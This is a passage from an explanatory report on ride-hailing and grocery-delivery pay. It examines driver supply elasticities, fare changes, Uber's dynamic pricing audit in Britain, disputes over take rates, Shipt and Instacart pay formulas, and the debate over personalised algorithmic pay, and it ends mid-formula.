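Drivers with the higher guarantee were about 1 per cent more likely to be working in any of the hours it covered. Chen, Ding and colleagues used such responses and a model of drivers' choices to estimate an average elasticity of 0.46 for the decision whether to work in a given hour. Almost all of the extra time came from drivers who would not otherwise have worked that hour.

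The guarantee also made drivers more likely to work shortly before it began and for a few hours after it ended, an effect about a third as large as the one during the guaranteed hours. Chen, Ding and colleagues attribute this to the burden of starting a shift. A driver already in the busy part of town loses little by staying another hour, while a driver at home needs a better reason to go out. It is therefore much cheaper for a platform to get drivers to extend a shift than to start one, and a model that leaves out the burden of starting will greatly overstate what an incentive can do.

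Drivers might have found the extra hours by driving less for Lyft instead of giving up free time. To check, the researchers looked separately at drivers whose cars were too old for Lyft, which required a 2003 model or newer while Uber accepted cars from 2001 on. These drivers responded much as the others did.

At least one of the researchers disclosed a financial relationship relevant to the work. The later journal version (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the same experiment, so it too describes drivers who learned of a multiplier in advance, before fixed upfront pay offers became common. Drivers who see a sum for each job can be choosy about jobs as well as hours, and the experiment cannot show how much that matters.

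### Which drivers respond, and at what hours

Drivers' responses varied widely around the average of 0.46. Chen, Ding and colleagues divided their data into 1,344 groups by hour of the week, sex and four age bands. The group at the 75th percentile responded almost six times as strongly as the group at the 25th. Drivers responded most in the evenings. Men responded more than women on average, and older drivers more than younger ones.

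Some of this reflects differences in the reservation wage, the lowest pay a person will accept to work a given hour. For a typical driver it is fairly low during the day, starts to rise in the late evening, peaks at about 4 a.m. and falls until 9 a.m. Women's reservation wages were on average 106 per cent higher than men's. A high reservation wage may reflect another job or work at home, as well as a preference for rest.

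The model also sorts drivers into three types: those who drive only occasionally, those who drive regularly by day and in the evening, and those who rarely drive by day, possibly because they have another job. A $2 bonus at noon might bring out many of the second group and almost none of the third. Software that applies one elasticity to a whole city will therefore overpay at some hours and attract too few cars at others. Estimating a separate response for each type would fix this, but it would also give the platform a reason to offer different people different pay.

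Estimates made without an experiment can be much higher. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues fitted a model to the hours and pay of 197,517 Uber drivers in twenty American cities and found a median elasticity of 1.92, and 1.72 for all the drivers together. Drivers who worked only a few hours a week had the highest elasticities, since they could choose the best-paid hours. Someone who already drives 40 hours a week has less room to do so. The model leaves out the effort and expense of starting a shift, so it probably overstates how strongly drivers would respond to a short bonus.

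Chen, Chevalier and colleagues also tested their model against a randomised offer in Orange County, California, where Uber promised some drivers 10 per cent more for three weeks. In the first week, drivers with the offer averaged 12.28 hours and drivers without it averaged 12.32. The researchers suggest that many drivers noticed the offer only when extra money appeared on their earnings statements. The offer covered only trips that began in the county and required drivers to accept nearly every request, so actual pay rose by only about 2.3 per cent. The model predicted hours in the next two weeks about equally well for both groups, but such a small pay rise is a weak test.

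In the concert example, the outcome depends heavily on the elasticity of driver supply. With an elasticity of 1.2, the market clears at about $15.30, and drivers supply about 167 rides an hour. With an elasticity of 0.46, it clears at about $18.70, and drivers supply about 133. Higher pay brings out more drivers in both cases, but in the second, nearly three quarters of the gap between ride requests and supply closes because customers decide not to ride.

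None of these experiments measured exactly how drivers respond to a surge outside a concert. They raised pay across a city for hours or weeks, and drivers usually knew in advance. During a concert surge, the drivers who matter most may be those already working ten streets away, who can reach the venue without working more hours.

### Moving toward the surge

A fault that hid Uber's heat map from some drivers but not others in ten large cities made it possible to measure this movement. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) compared how the two groups' behaviour changed when the fault began. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups and of anything that affected both alike, such as rain.

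Seeing the surge map explained between 10 and 60 per cent of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves, drew them toward areas with higher surge, and raised their revenue from surged trips by up to 70 per cent. Uber supplied the data and lists the study among its own research.

Drivers might have come to Madison Square Garden because they knew the concert was ending. Comparing drivers with and without the surge map helps address this doubt. Both groups could know about concerts, so the difference between them shows that drivers relocate in response to the displayed prices.

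The 70 per cent figure is a maximum and covers only surged trips. It also measures the advantage of drivers who could see the map over those who could not. Some of that advantage probably came from reaching customers first, and would shrink if everyone had the map. The outage is therefore better evidence that the map changes where drivers go than that it makes drivers as a group better off.

### When pay rises for everyone

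Competition between drivers matters even more when a platform changes pay across a whole city. In an experiment, a small group gets slightly better terms and works slightly more, so the number of customers available to each driver hardly changes. When fares rise for everyone, many drivers work longer and customers take fewer trips, so each driver waits longer between jobs.

Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, traced this process through Uber's fare changes in 36 American cities between June 2014 and January 2017. They measured the ordinary fare as the price of a six-mile, sixteen-minute trip without surge pricing. Uber changed this fare several times in every city and cut it sharply in many of them in January 2015 and January 2016. They analyzed rises and cuts together and reported the results as the effects of a rise.

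In the first week after a 10 per cent rise, drivers' hourly earnings were about 6 per cent higher. By the eighth week, the gain was about 1 per cent, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The average gain over the whole period was 0.7 per cent, also indistinguishable from zero.

Hourly earnings are roughly the pay for an hour with a passenger multiplied by utilisation, here counting only time with a passenger. A 10 per cent fare rise lowered utilisation by about 7 per cent. It also lowered the average surge multiplier by about 2 per cent, because a higher ordinary fare leaves fewer moments when requests outrun drivers. Together these changes leave

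1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 ≈ 1.003

so hourly earnings end up about where they started.

Suppose drivers in a city work 1,000 hours, spend 500 of them with passengers and earn $40 for each passenger hour. They earn $20,000 in total, or $20 an hour. After the fare rise, a passenger hour pays about $43.10. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found that passenger hours fell by about 2.5 per cent, which leaves 487.5. For utilisation to fall to 46.5 per cent, working hours must have risen to about 1,048. Drivers now earn about $21,000, which is still about $20 an hour. The extra $1,000 pays for 48 extra hours, most of which drivers spend waiting.

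Customers get shorter waits in return, since a free car is more likely to be nearby. The median wait fell by about 6 per cent, but this was not enough to stop the number of trips from falling.

*Labor Market Equilibration* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2017), an earlier version of the study, also found that hourly earnings returned to their old level within about eight weeks. The two versions give different results for hours worked.

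| Effect of a 10 per cent fare rise | 2017 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly earnings after about eight weeks | No detectable change | No clear change |
| Utilisation | Down about 8 per cent | Down about 7 per cent |
| Average surge | Down about 2 per cent | Down about 2 per cent |
| Number of active drivers | No discernible change | Up |
| Total hours worked | Down | Up |

Uber was growing quickly in every city, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a fare change on total hours from ordinary growth. The 2017 version used synthetic controls, comparing each city that had a fare change with a combination of other cities that had followed a similar path until then. The 2023 version used fewer cities and instead assumed that each city grew at its own steady rate, an assumption the researchers had avoided in the earlier version because they worried that growth was not steady.

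Because of this disagreement, the two versions have opposite conclusions about who gains. In 2017, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle read the fall in hours as a sign that fare cuts had made driving for Uber a better deal. In 2023, they read the rise in hours as a sign that fare increases made drivers better off and passengers worse off. They argued that people would not choose to work more unless the work had become more attractive, though it had not become much better paid. Drivers also save some fuel when they spend more time waiting, but only around six cents an hour. That figure uses the researchers' assumed cost of 30 cents a mile, with cars moving about 30 per cent more slowly when empty. The hourly gain fades in both versions, and that finding deserves more confidence than either account of who benefits.

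The same process ran in reverse when Uber cut fares. Over the whole period, its ordinary fares fell, drivers carried passengers for a substantially larger share of each hour, and their hourly earnings before expenses showed no clear trend.

Hall and Knoepfle were employees and shareholders of Uber, and Horton's wife had been both. Under the research contract, Uber did not review the manuscript before publication. The finding is convenient for Uber, which had cut its fares, but it is not unique to the company. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle compare it with earlier research on American estate agents, who earn a fixed percentage of each sale. When house prices rise, more people become agents, each sells fewer houses, and earnings hardly change.

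The slow adjustment also affects how a platform should test its software. A month-long trial of higher pay would capture the early rise in hourly earnings but miss much of the decline. An experiment on a small group of drivers would miss the decline however long it ran. Software trained on either test would overestimate how much a general pay rise helps drivers.

All this depends on anyone being able to log on at any time, as Uber's drivers generally could between 2014 and 2017, and on fares and pay moving together, which they no longer necessarily do. Any increase in pay per trip could erode in the same way, including one from a guarantee such as Lyft's, unless something limits the hours drivers work. Drivers who log off together to trigger a surge are trying to impose such a limit themselves.

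### What the freedom to choose hours is worth

Drivers who keep logging on when hourly earnings are modest may be getting something besides money. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues tried to value it by defining a driver's surplus as pay minus the reservation wage. Someone who would work a given hour for $12 and earns $20 has a surplus of $8. Because reservation wages vary from hour to hour, a driver who can choose hours freely works only when the surplus is positive.

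The researchers inferred reservation wages from drivers' choices between September 2015 and April 2016. If a driver works an hour that pays $15 and skips another that pays $25, the driver's time must have been worth more in the second hour. Some of this variation is predictable, as when a driver has a weekday job. The rest comes from events such as a child falling ill. For the median driver, the standard deviation of the unpredictable changes from one hour to the next was about $13, which was large compared with hourly pay.

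Most drivers worked part-time, and a driver who worked a particular three-hour block one week had only a 47 per cent chance of working the same block the next week.

The median driver earned $330 a week before vehicle costs, and the model put the surplus at $154. The researchers then calculated what would remain if drivers lost some of their freedom but hourly pay stayed the same:

- If drivers could respond to daily and weekly events but not to hourly ones, the median surplus would fall to $49.
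- If they had to choose whole eight-hour shifts, as taxi drivers do, it would fall to $19.
- If they had to commit to a schedule for a month, it would be close to zero, and most would hardly drive at all.

People who drove more than 37 hours a week also valued the freedom to choose their hours. Their average surplus was $513 a week under Uber's arrangement and $126 under taxi-style shifts.

These comparisons make the alternatives look stricter than most jobs are. An employee with a sick child can usually call in sick, as Chen, Chevalier and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation also leaves out any change in pay if thousands of drivers left. It covers people who had already chosen to drive for Uber, and they probably care more about flexible hours than other workers do. When the researchers assumed that drivers predicted their pay less accurately, the median surplus in a sample of 1,000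 drivers fell from $160 to $127, but the relative losses under stricter schedules hardly changed.

Chen, Ding and colleagues, whose model includes the cost of starting a shift, also found that drivers would demand much higher pay to accept fixed schedules. Drivers minded being limited to certain hours of the day much more than being limited to weekdays or weekends, and women gained especially from being able to change plans at short notice. The two models gave substantially different dollar values for flexibility, so those figures are less reliable than the finding that drivers value it highly.

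Uber supplied the data for *The Value of Flexible Work* through Emily Oehlsen, a co-author and Uber employee. The company could check how the paper described confidential information but could not dispute the findings. Two other co-authors, Chevalier and Rossi, had no material financial ties to Uber.

The same freedom helps explain why a fare rise does so little for hourly earnings. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues note that because Uber did not cap the number of drivers, pay in any hour depended on what the last person to log on would accept. A platform could protect hourly earnings by limiting who may work and when, but drivers would lose some of the surplus they gain from choosing their hours. The researchers estimate that the median driver would need 54 per cent higher pay to make up for losing the ability to adjust from hour to hour.

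## What happened to pay when opaque algorithms replaced published formulas?

Most experiments on how drivers respond to pay date from years when drivers could check their pay for a trip against a published rate. Platforms have since moved to offers that only they can compute. An Uber spokesman told The Markup in 2022 that the company had seen no effect on earnings in cities that had used upfront fares for more than six months. Uber holds the records needed to confirm this, so outsiders have had to pool whatever data workers could obtain. The resulting findings are less reassuring, though some rest on very few workers.

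### An audit built from data requests

Five Oxford computer scientists, led by Reuben Binns and Jake Stein, carried out the most detailed of these studies, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers and helps them get their data. British data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 Uber drivers authorised the non-profit to request theirs. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, and the researchers used them to reconstruct more than 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024.

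Drivers helped choose what to measure. Several were angry that Uber had removed the customer's fare from their weekly reports. One had asked a passenger and learned that she paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking.

Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The main comparison is between the year before the London launch and the year after. Most of the drivers worked in London.

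### Two ways to count an hour

Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and ready to accept a trip. Uber counts and pays for only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. The researchers calculated hourly pay under both definitions, adjusting for inflation but not for fuel, insurance or other vehicle costs.

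| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per logged-in hour (tribunal's definition) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour on a job (Uber's definition) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Utilisation implied by the two | 60% | 53% | |

The last row is the first divided by the second, and it accounts for most of the fall. Drivers earned slightly less for each hour on a job and spent a much smaller share of their time on jobs. In most months after the start of 2023, they spent longer waiting for the next trip than carrying passengers. Calculations using Uber's definition would have missed most of the loss.

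Higher fares or more drivers would be expected to lengthen drivers' waits between trips. Uber's earlier fare rises in American cities lengthened waits, but higher pay for each busy hour made up for them. In Britain, passengers paid more but drivers' pay for each busy hour slipped, so nothing offset the extra waiting. Some drivers in the study blamed a recruitment drive, and one put the number of newcomers at 10,000. If they were right, part of the fall in pay would have happened under the old formula too.

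The researchers used the Retail Prices Index to adjust for inflation. It usually shows higher inflation than the consumer price measures that official statisticians prefer, so the true fall was probably somewhat smaller than 14 per cent.

### A stable average and a larger share

Under the old system Uber kept a fixed 25 per cent on every trip. Afterwards the mean take rate stayed at 25 per cent, which supports Uber's statement that its share had been stable for years, but the median rose to 29 per cent. The researchers did not deduct passenger discounts or outside fees such as London's congestion charge, both of which Uber subtracts in the weekly averages it has shown drivers since the end of 2024.

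The mean and median take rates differ because Uber kept very little on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger's fare on others. For example, five trips with take rates of 40, 35, 29, 21 and zero per cent have a mean of 25 and a median of 29. On some real trips, Uber kept more than half of the fare.

Neither figure measures how much money changed hands, because both give cheap and expensive trips equal weight. Suppose Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare. The average take rate is 25 per cent, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34 per cent. The researchers did find higher take rates on more expensive trips. After paying the driver, Uber kept £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on a job, up 38 per cent from £8.47 earlier.

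Dynamic pricing probably did not cause all of that rise. The earlier period starts in January 2020, when, according to the researchers, the commission was still 20 per cent, and they do not say they adjusted the two sums for inflation. The comparison also skips the year from February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, when the field in Uber's files that had held the passenger's fare appeared to hold something else.

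Binns says in the University of Oxford's *Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) that the more the customer pays, the less the driver earns per minute. The evidence is a chart that groups trips by Uber's share of the fare. This grouping would produce much of the pattern even if fares and pay were unrelated, because the trips with the largest Uber share would be those that happened to combine a high fare with low pay. The chart does show that drivers can no longer count on earning more when the passenger pays more, as they could under a fixed commission.

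### Which drivers lost, and whether they could have seen it coming

The researchers had records for 114 drivers covering the full year before and the full year after the change. Of these drivers, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, or 8 per cent. The researchers call this a larger drop than the 14 per cent fall across all drivers, which makes sense only if the 14 per cent is adjusted for inflation and the 8 per cent is not.

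The winners and losers had earned similar amounts before 2023. A gap then opened, and partly closed towards the end of 2024. Neither hours worked nor years of experience explained it, though the winners accepted a slightly larger share of the trips Uber offered. Some of the gap must be luck, because sorting drivers by how their pay changed will always produce two groups that diverge, but luck alone would not put four fifths of drivers in the losing group.

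Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than sixty facts about each, and used it to predict pay in a later year. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing the average. The researchers concluded that dynamic pricing had made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

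The rest of their results do not fit this conclusion well. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, which would be strange if the old relationship between a trip and its pay had vanished. A score of −54 looks more like the result of an unstable model or another change in how Uber filled in its files. A model trained and tested on 2023 trips scored 0.86, the same as in 2022, so pay was still fairly predictable for someone with sixty variables and a large pool of trips. Drivers may well be right that pay became harder for them to predict, but this test is weak evidence for that.

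### How much of the fall the algorithm caused

The researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because they had no comparison group and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers could all have changed in the same months. This problem does not apply to the spread of take rates, because a fixed commission cannot produce one.

Uber introduced the system in London several months before it finished the rollout elsewhere, so drivers in other cities might have served as a comparison group. But Uber did not announce exact dates for each region, and the sample outside London was small.

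The drivers were also volunteers, 258 out of about 100,000 in the country, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation are more likely to have had trouble with Uber. This is a bigger problem for estimating the level of pay than the change in it, because a dissatisfied driver's records are as unrepresentative before 2023 as after.

In a response quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said it did not recognise the figures. It said UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier. Total pay can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer, and Uber gave no hourly figure. Worker Info Exchange also made a weak claim, that drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year, which it derived from a rise in Uber's worldwide commission rather than from drivers' records.

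### Three drivers, 45 drivers and 1.4 million trips

American estimates of the take rate are higher than the British ones and vary more. The most widely reported comes from Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, who in June 2026 published an analysis of about 50,000 trips by three drivers. The drivers worked in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) explains that Sherman chose drivers who had spent at least five years in the same city and mostly did standard trips, so that a change of city or service would not distort the trend.

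Sellers (2026) reports in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* that the three drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar passengers paid in Uber's early years. Their share fell to about 60 cents after Uber cut pay ahead of its 2019 stock market listing. After upfront pricing arrived in mid-2022, fares rose and pay stagnated. Sherman concluded that Uber's average take rate, before deducting insurance, had passed 50 per cent in many American cities. The drivers' long records are good evidence of how the split changed for them, but three drivers are too few to establish a figure for many cities. Uber objected that the study based sweeping national claims on a few individual stories.

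*FairFare* covers more people and shows a different trend. Its developers first considered putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Union members warned that passengers might complain and Uber might suspend the driver, so the developers instead used a payroll data service that could retrieve both the fare and the driver's pay once a driver logged in. Through a Colorado union, they collected data on 76,625 Uber trips that 45 drivers made between 2017 and 2024.

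Uber's average take rate was 30 per cent, excluding tips, taxes, tolls and bonuses. It peaked at about 44 per cent in 2021–22 and fell to about 24 per cent in 2024, when Sherman's drivers were doing worse. One possible reason for the difference is that *FairFare* counts the fees Uber charged to the driver, which may leave out insurance costs that Uber lists separately. *FairFare* also excludes trips on which Uber lost money, which raises the average. Before seeing their own results, the drivers guessed that Uber kept 55 per cent of their fares. It had kept 33 per cent, and they thought 21 per cent would be fair.

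The Colorado data also bear on the case for surge pricing, which depends on the higher fare reaching drivers. Customers paid an average of $30.64 on surge trips, compared with $24.71 on all trips. Of that $5.93 increase, 20 cents went to drivers' base pay, 54 cents to tips and $2.94 to Uber's fee. The remaining $2.25 or so may be the flat surge sums that Uber now pays drivers, since *FairFare* excludes bonuses. Even if drivers received all of it, Uber kept more of the increase than it passed on.

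Other estimates mostly fall between these two. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a drivers' union's analysis of 1.4 million trips, estimated that Uber took $4.69 from an average trip in 2019 and $13.06 in 2024, about 35 per cent of the fare. Consumer Reports found in June 2026 that Uber and Lyft took between 43 and 49.5 per cent in its tests. In one test, Jalopnik reports, passengers paid $126 for six trips with a driver in Portland, Oregon. The driver received $66, Uber received $58.41, and the rest went to city and airport fees. Uber called the study's methodology flawed in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026).

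*The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026), from the driver-app company Gridwise, covers recent national trends. In 2025, customers paid nearly 10 per cent more and platform fees per trip rose by more than 33 per cent, while drivers' gross pay rose by 3.6 per cent.

### What counts as the platform's share

Much of the disagreement is about insurance. American states require platforms to carry commercial insurance for each ride, which Uber pays for out of the fare, while British drivers buy their own. A British take rate of 29 per cent and an American one of 50 per cent therefore cover different costs.

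Uber divides the fare among the driver, commercial insurance, government fees and its own service fee, in that order. Suppose a customer pays $40, of which $18 goes to the driver, $10 to insurance, $2 to government fees and $10 to the service fee. Uber's take rate is 55 per cent if it includes everything the driver doesn't receive, 50 per cent if it excludes government fees, and 25 per cent if it also excludes insurance. The driver gets 45 per cent of the fare whichever rate is used.

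| Source | What it measured | Take rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Not Even Nice Work* | 258 UK drivers after February 2023; drivers buy their own insurance | Mean 25%, median 29% |
| *FairFare* | 45 Colorado drivers, 2017–2024; only fees charged to the driver | 30% |
| Sherman, reported by Sellers | Three drivers in Texas and Florida, to 2026; insurance not deducted | Above 50% |
| Uber, reported by Sellers | Company figure, third quarter of 2025; insurance and third-party costs deducted | About 21% |

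Insurance can outweigh every other factor in how a fare is divided. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Finally Comes Clean With Take Rates* compares the weekly statements of two drivers in different cities. After expenses, Uber's take rate was just under 20 per cent for one and minus 75 per cent for the other, and insurance explains most of the difference. Gridwise puts insurance at about a fifth of the fare, according to The Drive's *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* (2026). BRG's *Analysis of the Economic Effects of NY VTL Article 44-B* (2026) puts it at about 27 per cent in New York. Uber and Lyft retained the consultants who wrote the BRG report, Wazzan, Klenk and colleagues, who argue for lower insurance requirements.

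Whether to deduct all of what Uber lists as "estimated commercial auto insurance and operational expenses" depends on whether it is really a cost. Sherman examined 100 trips that one driver made in the same car from Ithaca, New York, to Syracuse airport, about 60 miles away. The listed amount ranged from $13.75 to $50 (Sellers, 2026, *Uber's insurance story has a $5.8 billion problem*). The fare and the driver's pay explained the range, but the day, the hour and the type of service did not. The amount was $3 higher when the fare was $10 above average, and $4.30 higher when the driver's pay was $10 below average.

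An insurance premium for the trip should not depend on either number. If the line were what remained after the driver's pay and a fixed fee, it would rise by the full $10 each time. The results lie between these two cases, which suggests that the line mixes a real cost with some of the margin. According to Jalopnik, Uber says the amount "is not specifically tied to per-trip insurance costs". A company can reasonably spread a large insurance bill over its trips in proportion to the fare, but then a driver cannot use the line to work out what Uber kept on a particular ride. In the invented example, if insurance cost $6 and the other $4 went to Uber's operations, the take rate after government fees and insurance would be 35 per cent instead of 25.

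Uber's total insurance costs would help settle the matter, but they are also in dispute. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog found that the company's insurance reserves grew from $6.7 billion to $12.5 billion in two years, and accused it of setting aside more than it needs. Uber denies this. The reserves could also have grown because Uber expects more or larger claims.

In its response to Sherman, Uber also cited median pay of more than $30 per utilised hour in the United States, including tips. Utilised hours count only time on jobs, which is also how Uber defines working time in Britain. If American drivers spent 53 per cent of their logged-in time on jobs, as British drivers did after 2023, $30 would come to about $16 per logged-in hour before vehicle costs.

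Courts can order companies to hand over the records that would resolve such arguments. David Weil, an economist at Brandeis University, was the lead expert witness for Massachusetts in a case about whether Uber and Lyft drivers were employees, which the companies settled in 2024. In *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility* (2026), he writes that he had access to evidence the state had gathered from the companies over several years, which most researchers never see. He was a witness for one side, and he limits his account to what he said in open court, so other researchers cannot check his conclusions against the same data. He says later independent studies have supported many of them.

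Weil mainly disputes the companies' claim that drivers can choose their hours only if they are contractors. According to the CommonWealth Beacon opinion article *AG's settlement with Uber and Lyft leaves big worker protection issues unresolved*, no American employment law forbids flexible hours for employees, and the companies' lawyers dropped the argument during the trial. Even if drivers value flexibility as highly as the Uber studies found, they don't have to accept an opaque pay formula to get it.

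### Shipt's change of formula

Grocery delivery offers a cleaner comparison, because Shipt replaced a very simple formula. It used to pay its shoppers, who pick and deliver the groceries, $5 per order plus 7.5 per cent of the order's value, according to Calacci's *Bargaining with the algorithm*. The replacement paid for "effort", which Shipt said included the order's value, the estimated shopping time and the distance driven, according to Slashdot's *Shipt's Pay Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back*, but the company did not release the details.

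Dan Calacci built a text-message service called the Shipt Calculator that let shoppers pool their pay records. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022), Calacci and Pentland used records that 140 workers contributed in the summer of 2020. Average pay per order had gone up, but almost half of the workers had taken an unannounced pay cut, and many had worked shifts that paid less than their state's minimum wage.

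*Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* quotes Shipt's defence that average base pay had stayed "consistent overall" and was slightly higher in some markets. The workers' data do not contradict this. Under the old formula, a $200 order paid $20 and a $60 order paid $9.50, however long each took. A formula based on effort could reasonably pay less for a $200 order of a few expensive items and more for a $60 order of many cheap ones. Shoppers who had learned to pick expensive orders would earn less, even if Shipt spent the same total on pay.

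The 140 shoppers were volunteers, like the British drivers, so the proportion who lost pay may not hold for all shoppers. But unlike Uber's drivers, they could check the result exactly, because anyone who knows an order's value can calculate what the old formula would have paid.

### How Instacart pays for a batch

Instacart pays its shoppers by the batch, which is one or more orders handled together. It has changed its pay rules several times, and the changes largely concern who benefits from customers' tips. Before February 2019 it guaranteed shoppers $10 a batch including tips, and its own minimum payment was $3. Instacart could therefore owe the full $10 on a small batch with no tip, but only $3 if the customer tipped $7. It apologised in *State of Pay*, separated tips from its own payment, and raised its minimum to between $7 and $10 for shopping and delivery, or $5 for delivery alone.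 The payment also included 60 cents a mile.

Instacart later lowered its minimum pay per batch. Its *Creating New Ways to Earn* sets a minimum of $4 for the smallest and quickest batches and says the company may pay more for larger or more complex ones. Shoppers objected in a petition, *BREAKDOWN of HOW IT WORKS*, that the same small batch would previously have paid at least $7. Instacart adds at least $2 for batches with 50 pounds or more of items that each weigh at least 8 pounds. Shoppers see the tip before they accept a batch and keep all of it.

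Instacart also adds a boost to some batches when too few shoppers are nearby. According to the petition, the boost usually goes to batches that nobody has taken, typically because they have no tip, many items or a long drive. It rises until a shopper accepts or Instacart combines the order with another. This works like an auction that starts low, so pay will tend to stop rising near the lowest amount that any shopper looking for work would accept. A shopper who holds out for more risks losing the batch to someone else.

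Boosts may also let tips reduce what Instacart pays, though less directly than before 2019. Suppose two small batches start at $4, one with a $12 tip and one with no tip. A shopper takes the tipped batch at once, and Instacart pays $4. The other sits until boosts bring it to $10, all of which Instacart pays. The shopper who took the tipped batch keeps the full tip, but Instacart pays $6 less for that batch than for the other.

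## Are workers paid different amounts for the same job?

Instacart's boosts and surge pricing make pay depend on when and where a worker sees a job, so anyone there at the same moment could get the same amount, while personalised pay depends on data about the individual worker, so two people side by side could be offered different amounts for the same job.

Drivers can earn different amounts per hour under the same published tariff because some drive faster or choose better hours, so unequal earnings do not prove that pay is personalised. *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (Caldwell and Oehlsen, 2018) cites earlier research that traced the gender earnings gap among Uber drivers to differences in speed, experience, and when and where they drove.

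### Dubal's argument

The term "algorithmic wage discrimination" comes from Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) uses the term for paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, with changing formulas that draw on "location, individual behavior, demand, supply, or other factors". The term also covers decisions about who gets which job. Her definition is wider than personalised pay, since surge pricing fits it even when every driver in a zone sees the same bonus.

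Dubal studied ride-hailing drivers in California who were organising for better conditions. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the research took six years and involved thousands of hours interviewing and observing hundreds of Uber and Lyft drivers. Many had taken up driving to escape fixed schedules, but they still judged their pay by the hour and found it very hard to predict. Those who depended most on the income often compared driving to gambling.

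Dubal argues that large, well-financed companies should not make that kind of risk a condition of work. The comparison fits completion bonuses especially well. A driver three trips short of a bonus cannot know whether three suitable offers will arrive in time, and the company that set the target also runs the software that sends the offers.

The gambling objection would apply even if every driver saw identical offers, because pay that varies only by time and place can be just as unpredictable. Dubal's other main objection, that the practice violates the spirit of equal pay for equal work, applies most strongly to personalised pay. If a platform always paid one driver $8 and another $12 for the same trip, their pay would be predictable but unequal.

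American law does little about either problem. It sets minimum wages and forbids pay discrimination by sex, race and some other characteristics, but Dubal finds nothing else in employment law that makes the practice illegal. She argues that recent laws in California and Washington State specifically legalised it for some companies. She proposes a narrow ban that workers could not sign away. She thinks disclosure would not be enough, because the formulas keep changing and understanding one gives a worker no more power to change it. In Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, she adds that companies would then have to find ways to keep a flexible workforce on predictable wages.

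Interviews are good evidence of how unpredictable pay affects people, though drivers active in a campaign are probably unhappier than most. Interviews cannot show how the software calculates an offer. Dubal writes only that companies "perhaps" pay as little as the system calculates a worker will accept, and says of Uber's denial that "we have no way to judge the accuracy of this statement".

### Why a platform would want to personalise pay

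Suppose two passengers each want a trip, and each trip earns the platform $20 before it pays the driver. One driver, Ana, will take either trip for $8 or more, and another, Ben, will do so for $12 or more. If the platform has to offer both drivers the same amount, it earns more by offering $12. Both drivers then accept, and it keeps $16 after paying them $24. If it offered $8, only Ana would accept, and it would keep $12.

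If the platform knows both reservation wages, it can offer Ana $8 and Ben $12. It then pays out $20 and keeps $20. The platform gains the $4 that Ana loses, and the number of rides stays the same.

The result changes if Ben needs $15. Paying both drivers $15 would leave the platform only $10, so with a single rate it earns more by offering $8 and serving one passenger. With personalised offers, it serves both.

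| Ben's reservation wage | Pay rule | Offers | Trips served | Platform keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | Single rate | $12 to both | 2 | $16 |
| $12 | Personalised | $8 to Ana, $12 to Ben | 2 | $20 |
| $15 | Single rate | $8 to both | 1 | $12 |
| $15 | Personalised | $8 to Ana, $15 to Ben | 2 | $17 |

The effect of personalised pay depends on whether Ben's reservation wage is above or below $14. If it is below, personalised pay only moves money from Ana to the platform, and a ban would protect her. If it is above, a second passenger gets a ride and Ben gets work, while Ana is no worse off. Ben gains very little, because $15 is barely enough to make the trip worthwhile for him, but a ban would leave him without the work.

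The example assumes that the platform already knows what each driver will accept. In practice it would have to learn this from the offers each driver takes and refuses. Ana loses nothing by refusing an $8 trip, since she is indifferent between taking and refusing it at that price. If a few refusals led the software to estimate that she needed $12, she would gain $4 on every later trip. A pay rule that learns from refusals is therefore not incentive-compatible, and drivers who understood it would turn down work they were willing to do.

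### How readily drivers leave

Ana's other protection is a competing offer. If Lyft would pay her $11 for a similar trip, she would not accept $8 from Uber. Economists use the term monopsony for the power an employer has to set pay when workers do not readily leave. The economist Joan Robinson introduced the term in 1933.

Caldwell and Oehlsen use a standard formula for the most profitable wage:

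w = Y / (1 + 1/ε)

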